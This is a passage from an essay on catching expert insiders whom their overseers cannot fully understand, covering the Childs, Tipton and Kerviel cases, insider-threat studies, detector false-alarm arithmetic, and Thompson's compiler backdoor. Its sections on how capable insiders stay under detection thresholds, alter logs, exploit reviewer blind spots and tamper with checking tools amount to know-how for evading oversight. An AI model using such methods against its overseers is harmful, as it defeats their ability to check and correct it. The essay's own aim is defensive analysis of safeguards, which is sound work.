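In a report released in December 2023, the Air Force inspector general found that some members of the unit knew of as many as four incidents. A few who knew the most deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general thought a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

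Teixeira also had more access than he needed and little supervision. The inspector general found that night-shift staff could spend hours alone and that nobody monitored what they printed. The unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. This well-meant policy made it harder for a colleague to say that a technician should not be reading intelligence.

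The technician's skill had almost nothing to do with the failure to stop him. A supervisor does not need to understand a network to see someone copying secrets onto paper, and several people did see him do it. The main failure was in how people responded to the warnings. Those who had seen the most did not tell the security officials who could have had his access restricted, and he kept posting for months after he was first ordered to stop taking notes.

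## What happens when only the insider understands the system?

Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira relied mainly on access that their employers could have withheld. A San Francisco network engineer, an American lottery programmer and a French bank trader relied more on their knowledge, and they needed most of their access to do their jobs. The engineer had made himself the only person who could run the city's network, and the programmer wrote software that outside experts had to inspect. The trader knew how the bank's checks worked and what to say when one caught something.

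### Dependence on one expert

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department. Starting in 2005, he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that gave city departments email, databases and internet access. He had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, which made the equipment. The fullest account of what followed is the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), which draws on a six-month trial at which Childs admitted much of what he had done.

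At first all the network engineers could see the network's settings, and Childs and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, both had the administrator's password. When Ybanez came back in spring 2007 after many months on another project, Childs had changed the passwords and moved the backup copies of the settings off a server that other engineers could use. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password in case Ybanez passed it on to management. Ybanez said he would if they asked, because the password wasn't Childs's to keep.

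Their manager, Herbert Tong, learned of this in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away and Ybanez could not help. Tong understood the danger, but he was under pressure to finish the network and feared that Childs, who was working hard on it, would slow down if confronted. He hoped to finish within six to nine months and then move Childs to other work. If the city still lacked the password by then, he thought a new administrator could use the equipment's built-in recovery feature to set a new one.

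Tong's fallback disappeared over the following months, partly with his own consent. In December 2007 a power cut wiped the settings from one agency's network device, because Childs had stored them in memory that goes blank without power. When the agency's security officer objected, Childs replied that he was trying to stop intruders from using the recovery feature to get at the settings, and offered to disable the feature instead. The officer and Tong both agreed because it sounded like a sensible precaution. Childs then disabled it on every department's device. He could not disable it on the network's core devices, so he erased their permanent copies of the settings, which meant that restarting a core device to reset its password would also wipe its settings.

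Tong had told Childs not to store settings this way and did not know that Childs had done it throughout the network. Tong could not check, because even viewing the settings required the password. He also could not just appoint someone else, because a successor would have needed the password or a backup copy of the settings, and only Childs had either. The alternative was to rebuild the settings from nothing, which could have disrupted the city's services for days.

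Tong had one easy way to find out whether anyone but Childs could run the network. When Childs took long periods of leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to prove that he had not used them. He could instead have asked Ybanez to try them, which would not have required Tong to understand the network himself.

In February 2008 Tong ordered Childs to hand over the passwords. Childs refused, saying nobody else could run the network and that he had copyrighted its settings. In June he angrily confronted a security manager who was taking an inventory of the equipment, and the city then decided to reassign him. On 9 July his managers asked him for the passwords while technical staff listened by speakerphone so they could test whatever he gave them. He first claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work.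 He left with a city laptop that held the only backups. Police arrested him three days later.

The network kept running, but for twelve days the city could not repair it, change it, add a department to it or cut off Childs's access. Staff found devices in locked filing cabinets that could have given an outsider access to the network. The city postponed a planned power shutdown for fear that the network would lose its settings. Neither the city's engineers nor the experts it hired could get in, so the city could not regain control until Childs chose to return it. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the passwords and backups to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The first attempt to log in failed, and Childs had to supply more information.

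A jury convicted Childs of knowingly and without permission denying computer services to an authorised user. The trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison and later ordered him to pay the city almost $1.5 million. The California Court of Appeal rejected his argument that the law was meant for hackers who break in, not for employees with permission to use a system. Some offenses in the statute require unauthorised access, but this one does not, and the judges inferred that legislators had meant it to cover people who abuse lawful access. They also rejected his argument that he had denied the city nothing because the network never went down, holding that it was enough that the city had lost the ability to administer its own system. The judges accepted that not every misuse of a work computer is a crime.

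Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. He had a point about the meeting, since three experts testified that nobody should give out an administrator's password over a speakerphone. But he did not mention security when he refused at the meeting. He had also disclosed the locations of some network equipment, which the city kept confidential, in a copyright application that anyone could inspect at the Library of Congress.

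Childs's claim that only he could run the network is even weaker. Within days of regaining control, the city had assigned it to a team. Childs may well have been the best engineer in the department, but he created much of the capability gap by hiding information from his colleagues, who lacked that information more than they lacked skill.

### An insider who builds what others inspect

Eddie Tipton worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa, which supplied several state lotteries with random number generators, the computers that draw winning numbers. He wrote software for them, and according to the South China Morning Post he was also the association's director of information security for his last two years there. He sometimes acted as an overseer too, visiting Wisconsin during security audits of its lottery and carrying out an audit at the Maine lottery's offices.

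Tipton reportedly got the idea from a colleague. In 2005 an accountant at the association asked him, "Hey, did you put your secret numbers in there?" (Newser's *How Eddie Tipton Scammed $24M From the Lottery*, which summarises a USA Today article). The accountant had identified the risk without needing to read any code, and Tipton realised that nothing prevented him from adding them.

The association had an outside lottery security firm review its code, and the firm verified it as legitimate, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* (2016). The best evidence of why this review failed is the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). Wisconsin had kept its three old machines in locked storage after retiring them in 2013, so consultants could examine them. Elsewhere, prosecutors had no digital evidence because the computers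 Tipton had worked on no longer existed or no longer held their original contents.

The consultants found that one file on the Wisconsin machines differed from the one the association had submitted for verification. The machines drew numbers at random on most days, but on three dates a year, if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening, the altered file produced numbers that Tipton could work out in advance. Only four of roughly 300 draws between December 2007 and December 2010 met those conditions. The consultants re-created all four on the original machines and got exactly the numbers the lottery had drawn, including those that won a $2 million jackpot in 2007.

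So certification missed the flaw because the firm had approved different software from what the machines were running. How the two came to differ is less certain. Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed the 2007 jackpot, told investigators that Tipton had described assembling the program in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online. According to Rhodes, Tipton said he had slipped in his own file, which matched the genuine one on basic comparisons. Rhodes was an accomplice repeating what he had been told, and he spoke under an agreement with prosecutors. Fox News reported instead that the extra code was added after the review, which is consistent with Tipton's work on Wisconsin's software in late 2007, shortly before the first rigged draw. In both versions, the inspectors relied on Tipton, the man they were inspecting, to ensure that the lotteries received the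 software they had reviewed.

More testing of the machines would probably not have helped much unless someone happened to test the right date, and even then the numbers would have looked random to anyone who did not know how the file generated them. Reading the code was more promising. The consultants did not need Tipton's help to find the altered file, and earlier reviewers had missed it mainly because they did not have the actual machines. Years earlier, someone other than Tipton could have compared the file on a working machine with the certified version, provided they used a method he could not fool.

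A lottery ticket that Tipton bought in Des Moines in December 2010 exposed him. It won $16.5 million in a game called Hot Lotto, but as a lottery employee he could not collect the prize. He gave the ticket to Rhodes, who tried to redeem it through other people. Almost a year later, hours before the deadline, lawyers for a trust based in Belize presented it (GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction*). The lawyers would not say who had bought it, so the Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation.

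The investigation stalled until October 2014, when the authorities released video from the shop that sold the ticket. The buyer's hood hid his face, but an employee of the Maine lottery recognised the voice of a man who had audited its security, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*. A web developer at the Iowa Lottery recognised it too. Neither needed to understand random number generators to identify him. The lottery's rules required it to know who bought a winning ticket, and it was prepared to withhold $16.5 million until it did.

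The same sort of check had not caught the Wisconsin fraud. Rhodes claimed that jackpot under his own name and had the money paid to a company. He received about $783,000 after tax, and Wisconsin had no obvious reason to connect him with a programmer in Iowa. Tipton might have gone on winning if he had found someone willing to buy the Iowa ticket for him instead of buying it himself.

The authorities were slow even after they had good reason for suspicion. A jury convicted Tipton in 2015, but the Iowa Supreme Court threw out the convictions in June 2017. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had waited too long to bring it (Laird 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge. He told the judge that he had written code that let him "technically predict winning numbers", but that he had thought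 he was exploiting a loophole, not breaking the law. He was sentenced in August 2017 to up to 25 years. He is now out on parole and says he is innocent (GGB News, *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole*), which is hard to reconcile with his plea and with the numbers the consultants reproduced.

### Talking a checker out of a correct suspicion

Jérôme Kerviel worked among the control staff at the French bank Société Générale before he became a trader there. His job was to trade turbo warrants, a type of investment that magnifies a client's gains and losses, and to offset most of the risk to the bank. From 2005 he also made unauthorised bets on whether shares and stock market indices would rise or fall. He hid even huge bets by entering fictitious trades of equal size in the opposite direction, so the bank's systems showed almost no risk.

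Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of its internal inspectors, counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind, as well as others that hid his profits. By the end of 2007 he had made and concealed about €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he built up a position of €49 billion, on a desk whose risk limit was €125 million. The bank discovered the position and sold it off over three days, losing €6.4 billion. The earlier gain reduced its net loss from the fraud to €4.9 billion.

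Kerviel knew when staff would check each type of trade, and he cancelled the fictitious ones before that happened. When the inspectors later searched the bank for similar frauds, one warning sign they looked for was someone who knew the controls well moving into trading. Despite Kerviel's knowledge of the controls, the inspectors found 74 occasions between June 2006 and January 2008 when control staff raised an anomaly in his trades by email. They linked 39 of these directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

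The staff who raised these alerts were mostly right that something was wrong. They asked Kerviel about it, and he gave them an explanation. Very few of them broke the bank's procedures, which required them to resolve discrepancies but did not require them to verify a trader's explanation or report a large anomaly to their superiors. Kerviel usually corrected or cancelled the trade, which made it easy to close the matter. In June 2007, for instance, accountants found a discrepancy of €1.1 billion, accepted that someone had recorded the wrong counterparty (the other party to a trade), and did not tell their managers. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, blamed recurring problems with the computer systems.

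He also varied the fictitious trades, so he seldom had to explain himself to the same people. A trading assistant from a separate division passed some of his answers to control staff, which made the answers more credible. He used forged emails to support his story seven times. Nobody had the job of putting all 74 alerts together, and a person who saw only one odd trade and one plausible email had less reason for alarm than someone who had seen them all.

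Kerviel's explanations were hard to challenge. On 8 January 2008 a member of the trading floor's support team asked him about eight trades that had produced an alarming level of risk. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late" and promised to correct the entry. She later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood him. A colleague pressed him the next day, Kerviel cancelled the trades, and the risk team considered the matter closed.

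A checker who doesn't understand a technical explanation feels that she ought to be able to say what is wrong with it before she rejects it. She may also suspect that she doesn't know the subject well enough, especially if the trader is busy, confident and profitable. Snowden's colleague had less excuse for accepting an answer about the overfull drive, since he did the same kind of work. But not understanding an answer is a reason to keep asking, or to ask somebody else.

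Kerviel's own managers were not much better able to oversee him. His immediate superior left in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. During that gap Kerviel's hidden position grew to about €5.5 billion, and in March he approved the earnings of his own main account. The new manager had no specific trading experience and told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but the fictitious trades had made that figure meaningless. The inspectors thought he would have found the fraud if he had regularly looked at the individual trades and where the profits came from.

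Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. In 2016 the French news site Mediapart described a report that found it barely plausible that his direct superior didn't know, given the number of alerts in 2007. The bank's inspectors concluded that his managers had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets but did not know about the large hidden ones. The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in that conclusion, and some of their own evidence counts against it. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's. His permitted activity could explain only about €3 million of the €25 million that supposedly came from trading on the bank's own account. If his managers knew, their failure had little to do with expertise, but the emails from control staff would still be good evidence that people found real anomalies and let him explain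 them away.

The bank discovered the fraud because one set of figures still included the eight trades after Kerviel had cancelled them. The accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks had received a copy of the data on 8 January, the day before he cancelled the trades. When they ran their calculation a week later, the trades appeared to require an enormous amount of capital. Kerviel gave them an explanation too, but the accountant who received it did not understand it and told his manager so.

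Over the next three days more people got involved, and several of them could not follow Kerviel's account either. Some still thought it was just a technical problem in how he had recorded the trades. He also learned from their questions that the calculation was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the counterparty he had named, so he said the real counterparty was a different bank. But the accountants now wanted a signed contract or another formal document, and on 18 January he sent a forged confirmation.

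That evening managers met to discuss the trades, and one suggested telephoning the other bank. They planned the call for the next day, a Saturday, and it revealed that the trades were fictitious. They could make the call without understanding Kerviel's explanation. He had sent control staff his first forged email the previous May, and a call to its supposed author might have exposed him eight months earlier.

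## How do organisations catch insiders who know the controls?

Famous cases such as Kerviel's, exposed by a phone call, and Tipton's, exposed by a lottery ticket, are a poor guide to how organisations usually catch insiders. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University began collecting cases of insiders who had misused computers, and eventually had several hundred. In most of the sabotage cases, the organisation learned of the attack because a system had failed or something in it looked wrong, and security monitoring seldom gave the first warning.

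### Forty-nine cases of sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider set out to damage an organisation or harm a particular person. All the organisations were in sectors that the US government considers critical, mostly telecommunications and information technology. The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and among Secret Service investigations. They used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. Each percentage they report leaves out the cases for which they lacked the relevant information.

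Some 86 per cent of these insiders had skilled technical jobs, most often as system administrators. On hiring, employers had given 57 per cent of the insiders administrator's rights and another 33 per cent some other privileged access. But by the time they attacked, 59 per cent had left, about half of those because they were fired, and only 43 per cent still had authorised access. In 26 per cent of cases the employer had not cut off a former worker's access, and in another 31 per cent the insider got in even though the employer had cut it off.

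People discovered about 95 per cent of the attacks through a system failure or an irregularity in a system or its data. People outside the security staff noticed 71 per cent. They included customers (24 per cent of cases) and supervisors (20 per cent), though several people often noticed the same attack. In some cases administrators found the damage at the same time as customers found they could not log in. The remaining 29 per cent overstates how many attacks security teams noticed, because the researchers counted system administrators as security personnel.

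The organisations' records were much more useful for finding the culprit. Investigators used system logs to identify the insider in 70 per cent of cases and telephone records in 28 per cent, even though 76 per cent of the insiders had tried to hide their identity, their actions or both. The NSA could likewise reconstruct most of Snowden's activity once it had a reason to look.

Logs are less helpful if the insider can alter them. One insider in the study repaired a network fault quickly, then planted destructive code and a false log entry showing that his supervisor had downloaded it. He presented both as evidence that the supervisor had caused the fault.

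### Thieves, programmers and worried colleagues

A later report, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (2008), covered 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications, including thefts and frauds. (CERT is Carnegie Mellon's computer security centre.) Its results were much the same as the sabotage study's. Organisations noticed 86 per cent of the incidents only after an irregularity or an outage, and people outside the security staff noticed 74 per cent. Automated tools played no part in detecting 80 per cent. The two reports provide less support than two independent studies would, because both drew on the same collection of about 150 cases. They probably share many incidents, since some 63 per cent of the organisations in the sabotage study were in this sector.

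How insiders were caught depended partly on the type of crime. *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) compared sabotage, fraud and theft of information across 116 cases. Sabotage was typically detected through a failure or irregularity, while theft of information was typically detected by non-technical means, with a system irregularity in only about half of the theft cases. This is to be expected, because copying a database, unlike deleting it, doesn't stop it from working.

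*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examined 30 of the sabotage cases and found that 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker before the sabotage. But 87 per cent had taken technical steps beforehand that their employers failed to detect, and 75 per cent had created access their employers did not know about.

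These 30 cases do not show that colleagues are better detectors than software. The worrying behaviour included lateness, mood swings, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code, which are also common among people who never sabotage anything. Without a comparison group of harmless employees, nobody can say how many false suspicions the same signs would have produced. Moore and colleagues also chose the cases because their files contained enough information, and they warned against generalising from them with any confidence.

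Some warnings were more specific, and co-workers still did not pass them on. Keeney and colleagues describe a network manager who watched his co-workers from home through a camera he had set up in the computer room. They put this down to his being a "weird tech guy", and some feared losing their jobs if they complained. After the company dismissed him, he told a former co-worker that he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down. He did so, stopping the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The former co-worker first mentioned the threat on a conference call with the researchers, where the company's vice president for information services heard of it for the first time.

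Insiders who wrote or altered software were rarer and in some ways harder to catch. In *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) found only 15 such cases among more than 200. In one, a manager at a state agency disabled the notice that a program sent to the security office whenever someone used a certain function, then committed fraud for over two years. The security office presumably took the absence of notices to mean that nobody was using the function.

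Another was a system administrator who feared losing his job and planted code set to wipe critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place. It failed on the day because of a programming error, which he allegedly corrected so that it would run a year later. A few months before that date, another administrator investigating a system error found the code and disabled it. The data at risk included a database that pharmacists used to check for dangerous combinations of drugs.

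Cappelli and colleagues thought that controls on software changes might have revealed the insider's work in all 15 cases before it did harm. Some of the organisations already had tools that recorded changes, but either the tools let one person release software without a second person's approval or nobody checked the records for unauthorised changes. Their claim is plausible for the state agency, where a reviewer would have seen someone switch off a security notice, but less certain for code whose purpose a reviewer might not recognise.

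### Frauds that lasted for years

Technical skill is only one way to be ahead of an overseer. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2012) studied 80 frauds in the financial sector, 67 of them by insiders. Only six of the 80 culprits were known to have technical jobs, yet in the 47 cases with enough dates to tell, the fraud went on for an average of 32 months before anyone detected it.

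Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for those by other staff. Frauds by accounting staff lasted 41 months, and those by customer service staff only 10. There were few cases in each job, but the pattern makes sense, because accountants were often the people who checked that others followed accounting procedures, whereas customer service work was easier for someone else to audit. Thieves who took small amounts at a time also tended to escape notice for longer than those who took a lot quickly.

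For six years, an accountant paid a fictitious employee from the payroll of her supervisor's business. The supervisor discovered that money was missing while preparing to buy a house. The supervisor needed no special skill to see that the account was short, but she might have looked years earlier or later.

The newest large collection of cases also concerns fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

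| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
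| Police | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |

More than half the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers, suppliers and other outsiders. The two kinds of monitoring together caught only one fraud in twenty, but they caught those sooner. Monitoring may be effective but used well by too few organisations, or it may catch the frauds that are easiest to spot and miss the others until somebody reports them. The figures fit both explanations, and they cannot show how many people audits deterred.

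Accidental discovery seems to have become less common. In ACFE's 2006 edition, accident accounted for 25 per cent of cases and tips for 34 per cent, according to a summary in Journal of Accountancy. But respondents that year could name more than one detection method for the same fraud, so the way ACFE counted may explain some of the apparent fall.

### The cases nobody found

All these figures describe only insiders who were discovered. The sabotage study could include an incident only if it did noticeable harm and someone recognised the harm as deliberate, traced it to an insider and reported it. The figures would therefore omit a saboteur whose work passed for an ordinary fault, or someone who copied files without leaving a trace. Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of security and law enforcement executives in which only 70 per cent could say whether insiders or outsiders had been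 responsible for the previous year's electronic crimes.

Organisations also keep quiet about insiders they catch. The Software Engineering Institute studied mainly prosecuted frauds and acknowledged that this might have biased its sample. It gave several reasons why victims do not prosecute, including the cost of pursuing small losses, light sentences and fear of bad publicity.

The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose 100 careless insiders and 100 skilled ones attack their employers, who discover 80 of the careless ones and 10 of the skilled. A researcher who studied the 90 known cases would find that almost nine in ten insiders were careless, although the true proportion was half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the finding that 61 per cent of known saboteurs used only simple methods is weak evidence that most saboteurs do.

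The studies are also biased in the other direction, against monitoring. If software blocks an attempt at sabotage, or an alert leads to a quiet dismissal, the case is unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper. The sabotage cases also date from a time when few organisations had software that looked for unusual behaviour. Monitoring may therefore be more effective than the studies suggest, and so may the most capable insiders.

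### Why most alarms are false

Anomaly detection software learns how each person normally uses a system and raises an alarm when their behaviour departs from that pattern. In 2005, Keeney and colleagues considered such tools expensive and "only minimally effective". Researchers now report much better results, at least on artificial data. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) describes a detector that found every malicious insider in one simulated set of records and about 80 per cent in a harder set.

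Even a good detector can flag mostly honest users when malicious insiders are rare. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 privileged users, of whom 5 are malicious. Its detector goes through a month of records, catches 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average it flags 4.5 malicious users and about 100 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the users it flags are malicious.

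The share of alarms that are real is hM / (hM + f(N − M)), where N is the number of users, M the number who are malicious, h the detector's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. Because M is so small relative to N, false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Now suppose the malicious users know how the detector works and keep their behaviour close to normal, which cuts the hit rate to 20 per cent. On average, the detector flags one of the five malicious users and still flags about 100 honest ones, so about 1 per cent of the alarms are real. An investigator must clear roughly 100 innocent people for each culprit, up from 22.

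The organisation might not notice the change, because the total number of alarms falls only from about 104 to 101, well within normal monthly variation. If investigators find one culprit, they cannot tell from the alarms whether there was only one or the detector missed four more.

Better software can reduce investigators' workload without catching more insiders. If the organisation cut its false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about 31 per cent of alarms would be real at the higher hit rate and 9 per cent at the lower one. At the lower hit rate, the detector would still miss four of the five insiders.

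*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that both rule-based and machine-learning detectors still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. A detector's overall accuracy score can also hide how many it produces. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models as detectors on records from an invented company, and two of them got the same score for their verdicts. One had a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent and flagged three people in all, while the other had a rate of 81.3 per cent and flagged 41.

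Alarms are more reliable when the thing they look for is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a working system that monitors employees' AI agents. Analysts judged 34 per cent of its alerts to be real and 49 per cent false, and most of the rest came from the company's own security testers. The real alerts most often concerned exposed passwords and other credentials, a frequent problem that usually involves no malicious insider. The 34 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that a detector for disloyal administrators would do as well.

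An organisation can plant a decoy file or server that nobody needs for their work and watch who opens it. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of such decoys. If the organisation raises an alarm only after a second contact with the same decoy, and honest users never return after the first, it has no false alarms. But it then catches only the malicious insiders who return, and someone who recognises the decoy or helped to install it has no reason to do so.

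Investigators can also dismiss a real alarm. Kerviel explained away dozens of alarms. If 99 alarms in 100 have an innocent explanation, an investigator will get used to hearing innocent explanations, and a capable insider can make up one that sounds much like the rest.

### What a more capable insider can avoid

Organisations can rely less on mistakes to expose insiders as those insiders become more capable. A better programmer than the administrator who set code to run on a birthday would have tested it, and it would have run on the first date. System failures are also less useful as evidence, because an insider who wants to steal for years has good reason to keep the systems running well, and a skilled saboteur may be able to make damage look like a fault. Monitoring for unusual behaviour is less effective when the insider knows what the software treats as normal, and logs are less reliable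 if the insider can alter them.

Whether colleagues report an insider depends more on the insider's discretion than on their technical skill. In 31 per cent of the sabotage cases, someone else, most often a co-worker, knew something of the insider's plans or activities. A brilliant engineer may boast or quarrel as much as anyone. But an insider who works alone and stays polite gives colleagues little to report, and even an explicit threat doesn't help the organisation if the person who hears it tells no one.

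The supervisor buying a house, the administrator investigating an unrelated error and the programmer who found Makwana's script at Fannie Mae all made their discoveries by luck. An organisation can't plan such discoveries, but it can make them more likely. Two of the three happened because another person with the necessary skill worked on the same machines. Nobody else could even view the settings on Childs's network in San Francisco, so no colleague could have found anything there by chance.

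Insiders have the least control over records that people outside the organisation hold. Knowing every check inside a bank does not let a trader change another bank's books, and a thief cannot easily stop customers from reading their statements. But outside records help only when the wrongdoing affects someone outside. When Snowden copied files, no customer lost money and no service stopped, so outsiders had nothing to notice until newspapers began to publish.

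## Which safeguards work when the overseer does not understand the work?

Organisations cannot rely on an insider making mistakes, so they try to arrange the work to make misuse difficult or unattractive. Some safeguards limit what any insider can do, however skilled, and require little of the overseer. Others need a colleague who is about as expert as the insider. Logs and audits work largely by making insiders fear punishment, so their effect depends on what insiders expect to happen if they break a rule.

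### Limiting what any insider can do

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The employer lists the tasks in a job and grants access to the files, systems and commands each one requires. It removes that access when the task ends, and checks now and then that nobody has kept access they no longer need. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, give the example of researchers, who need to enter their laboratory but not to open the personnel department's filing cabinets.

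Least privilege suits an overseer who doesn't understand the work. A researcher who cannot open the personnel files cannot leak them, and the overseer can be sure of that without understanding the research. But someone has to know what access the job requires, and the NSA's officials had to ask the administrators themselves. Least privilege also doesn't prevent misuse of access that the job requires. Childs, for example, needed the power to configure San Francisco's network in order to build it.

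Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For instance, one clerk adds suppliers to a firm's list, another pays the suppliers on it, and neither can do the other's job. Neither can steal this way without the other's help, but the other may help unknowingly. If the first clerk adds a fictitious supplier and sends in an invoice from it, the second may simply pay it.

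The division also fails when one person has power over both halves. The guide by Cappelli and colleagues describes a currency trader who had written much of the software his employer used to record, confirm and audit trades, and had built in obscure functions that hid his illegal ones. The auditors became concerned about him anyway, but their supervisor, who was also his, told them to stop raising the matter in case he became frustrated and left. A separate manager for the auditors would probably have helped more than better auditors. In another organisation, only supervisors could approve asylum claims, and one of them sold approvals for two years.

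Separation of duties assumes that insiders will not conspire. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan (2014) cite a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Outsiders can also try to organise a conspiracy by bribing more than one insider. Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009) reported that outsiders had recruited half of the insiders who stole or altered information for money.

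### What a second person adds

Under the two-person rule, one person begins a sensitive action and the system or lock blocks it until a second person uses their own key or password. The second person is supposed to check what the first is doing. Banks require two signatures on large cheques, and many software teams require a second programmer to review code before release. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that the rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's guards use a three-person version.

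The value of requiring a second person depends on what that person can recognise. A guard who knows no physics can see a technician slip something into a bag, but when a manager who cannot program approves a software change, the approval confirms only that the programmer asked for it.

The second person must also be free to refuse. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, even though opening its vault took two managers working together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves forced two managers to help by kidnapping their families. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

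Some simple arithmetic shows how much the skill of reviewers matters. Suppose several reviewers examine every change to a system, and each independently catches a fraction *c* of the bad ones. A bad change gets through only if all of them miss it. With *n* reviewers, the probability of that is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

Three reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of bad changes let 6.4 per cent (0.4³) through, while three who each catch 10 per cent let about 73 per cent (0.9³) through. The organisation would need 27 of the weaker reviewers to do as well as the three stronger ones, and would have to pay all 27 to read every change.

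Real reviewers are seldom independent, because people with similar training tend to miss similar things. Suppose that the same 30 per cent of bad changes are unrecognisable to all three of the stronger reviewers, and that each reviewer catches about 86 per cent of the rest. Each still catches 60 per cent overall, but together they let about 30 per cent through instead of 6.4 per cent. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would barely improve on that. An insider who knew the blind spot would send only bad changes that fell within it, and all of them would get through.

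Under compulsory leave, the employer requires the insider to take, say, two unbroken weeks off, suspends their access, and gives their work to another expert. This can expose a fraud that needs regular attention. For instance, a colleague running Kerviel's desk for two weeks would have received the control staff's questions about Kerviel's fictitious trades.

Leave works as a safeguard only if a replacement does the absent person's job, and nobody took over Childs's network while he was on leave. Leave also doesn't help against something that needs no attention from the insider, such as the file Tipton hid in the lottery's machines.

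Sometimes the replacement could discover the problem just by trying to do the job. Cappelli and colleagues describe a lead developer who kept the only copy of an important program's source code, the text that programmers read and edit, on his laptop. A month after learning that he faced demotion, he erased the laptop, and he resigned the next day. Police found an encrypted copy at his home, but the organisation waited more than six months in all before it could read the code. Until then it could run the program but not change it. A developer who covered for him for two weeks and tried to make one small correction would have found that she could not get the source code.

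### When the insider controls the checking tools

The organisation could keep running the program because it still had the executable, the version that a computer runs. Executables are very hard for people to read, so reviewers usually read the source code and assume that the executable matches it. Independent rebuilding tests that assumption by having someone other than the insider build an executable from the approved source code on a separate machine and compare it with the one in use. This would probably have exposed Tipton's altered file.

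The method depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into an executable. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how an insider could exploit this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. He had altered a Unix compiler in three steps:

1. He changed it so that, when it translated the program that checks users' passwords at login, it added a secret password that let him log in as anyone.
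2. A reader of the compiler's source code would easily have spotted this, so he added another change. When the compiler translated a new version of itself, it now put both changes into the new version.
3. He translated this source code once, installed the resulting compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

After that, each new compiler inherited the changes from the one before, and each new login program accepted the secret password, "with no trace in source anywhere", as Thompson put it.

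The usual checks all fail against this attack. Reviewers can read every line of source code and find nothing wrong, because the source code is clean. Rebuilding the compiler from that code doesn't help if the only compiler available to build it is the altered one. Tests show the login program accepting correct passwords and rejecting others, unless a tester happens to type the secret password. An expert could in principle study the executable, but Thompson had also tampered with the tool that displayed executables in readable form. The currency trader had similarly written the software used to audit him, but his auditors still found cause for concern.

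Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and accounts of the result differ. David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's online notes, someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the changes while fixing the problem. If the notes are right, Thompson exposed the compiler through a mistake that a more careful insider would have avoided.

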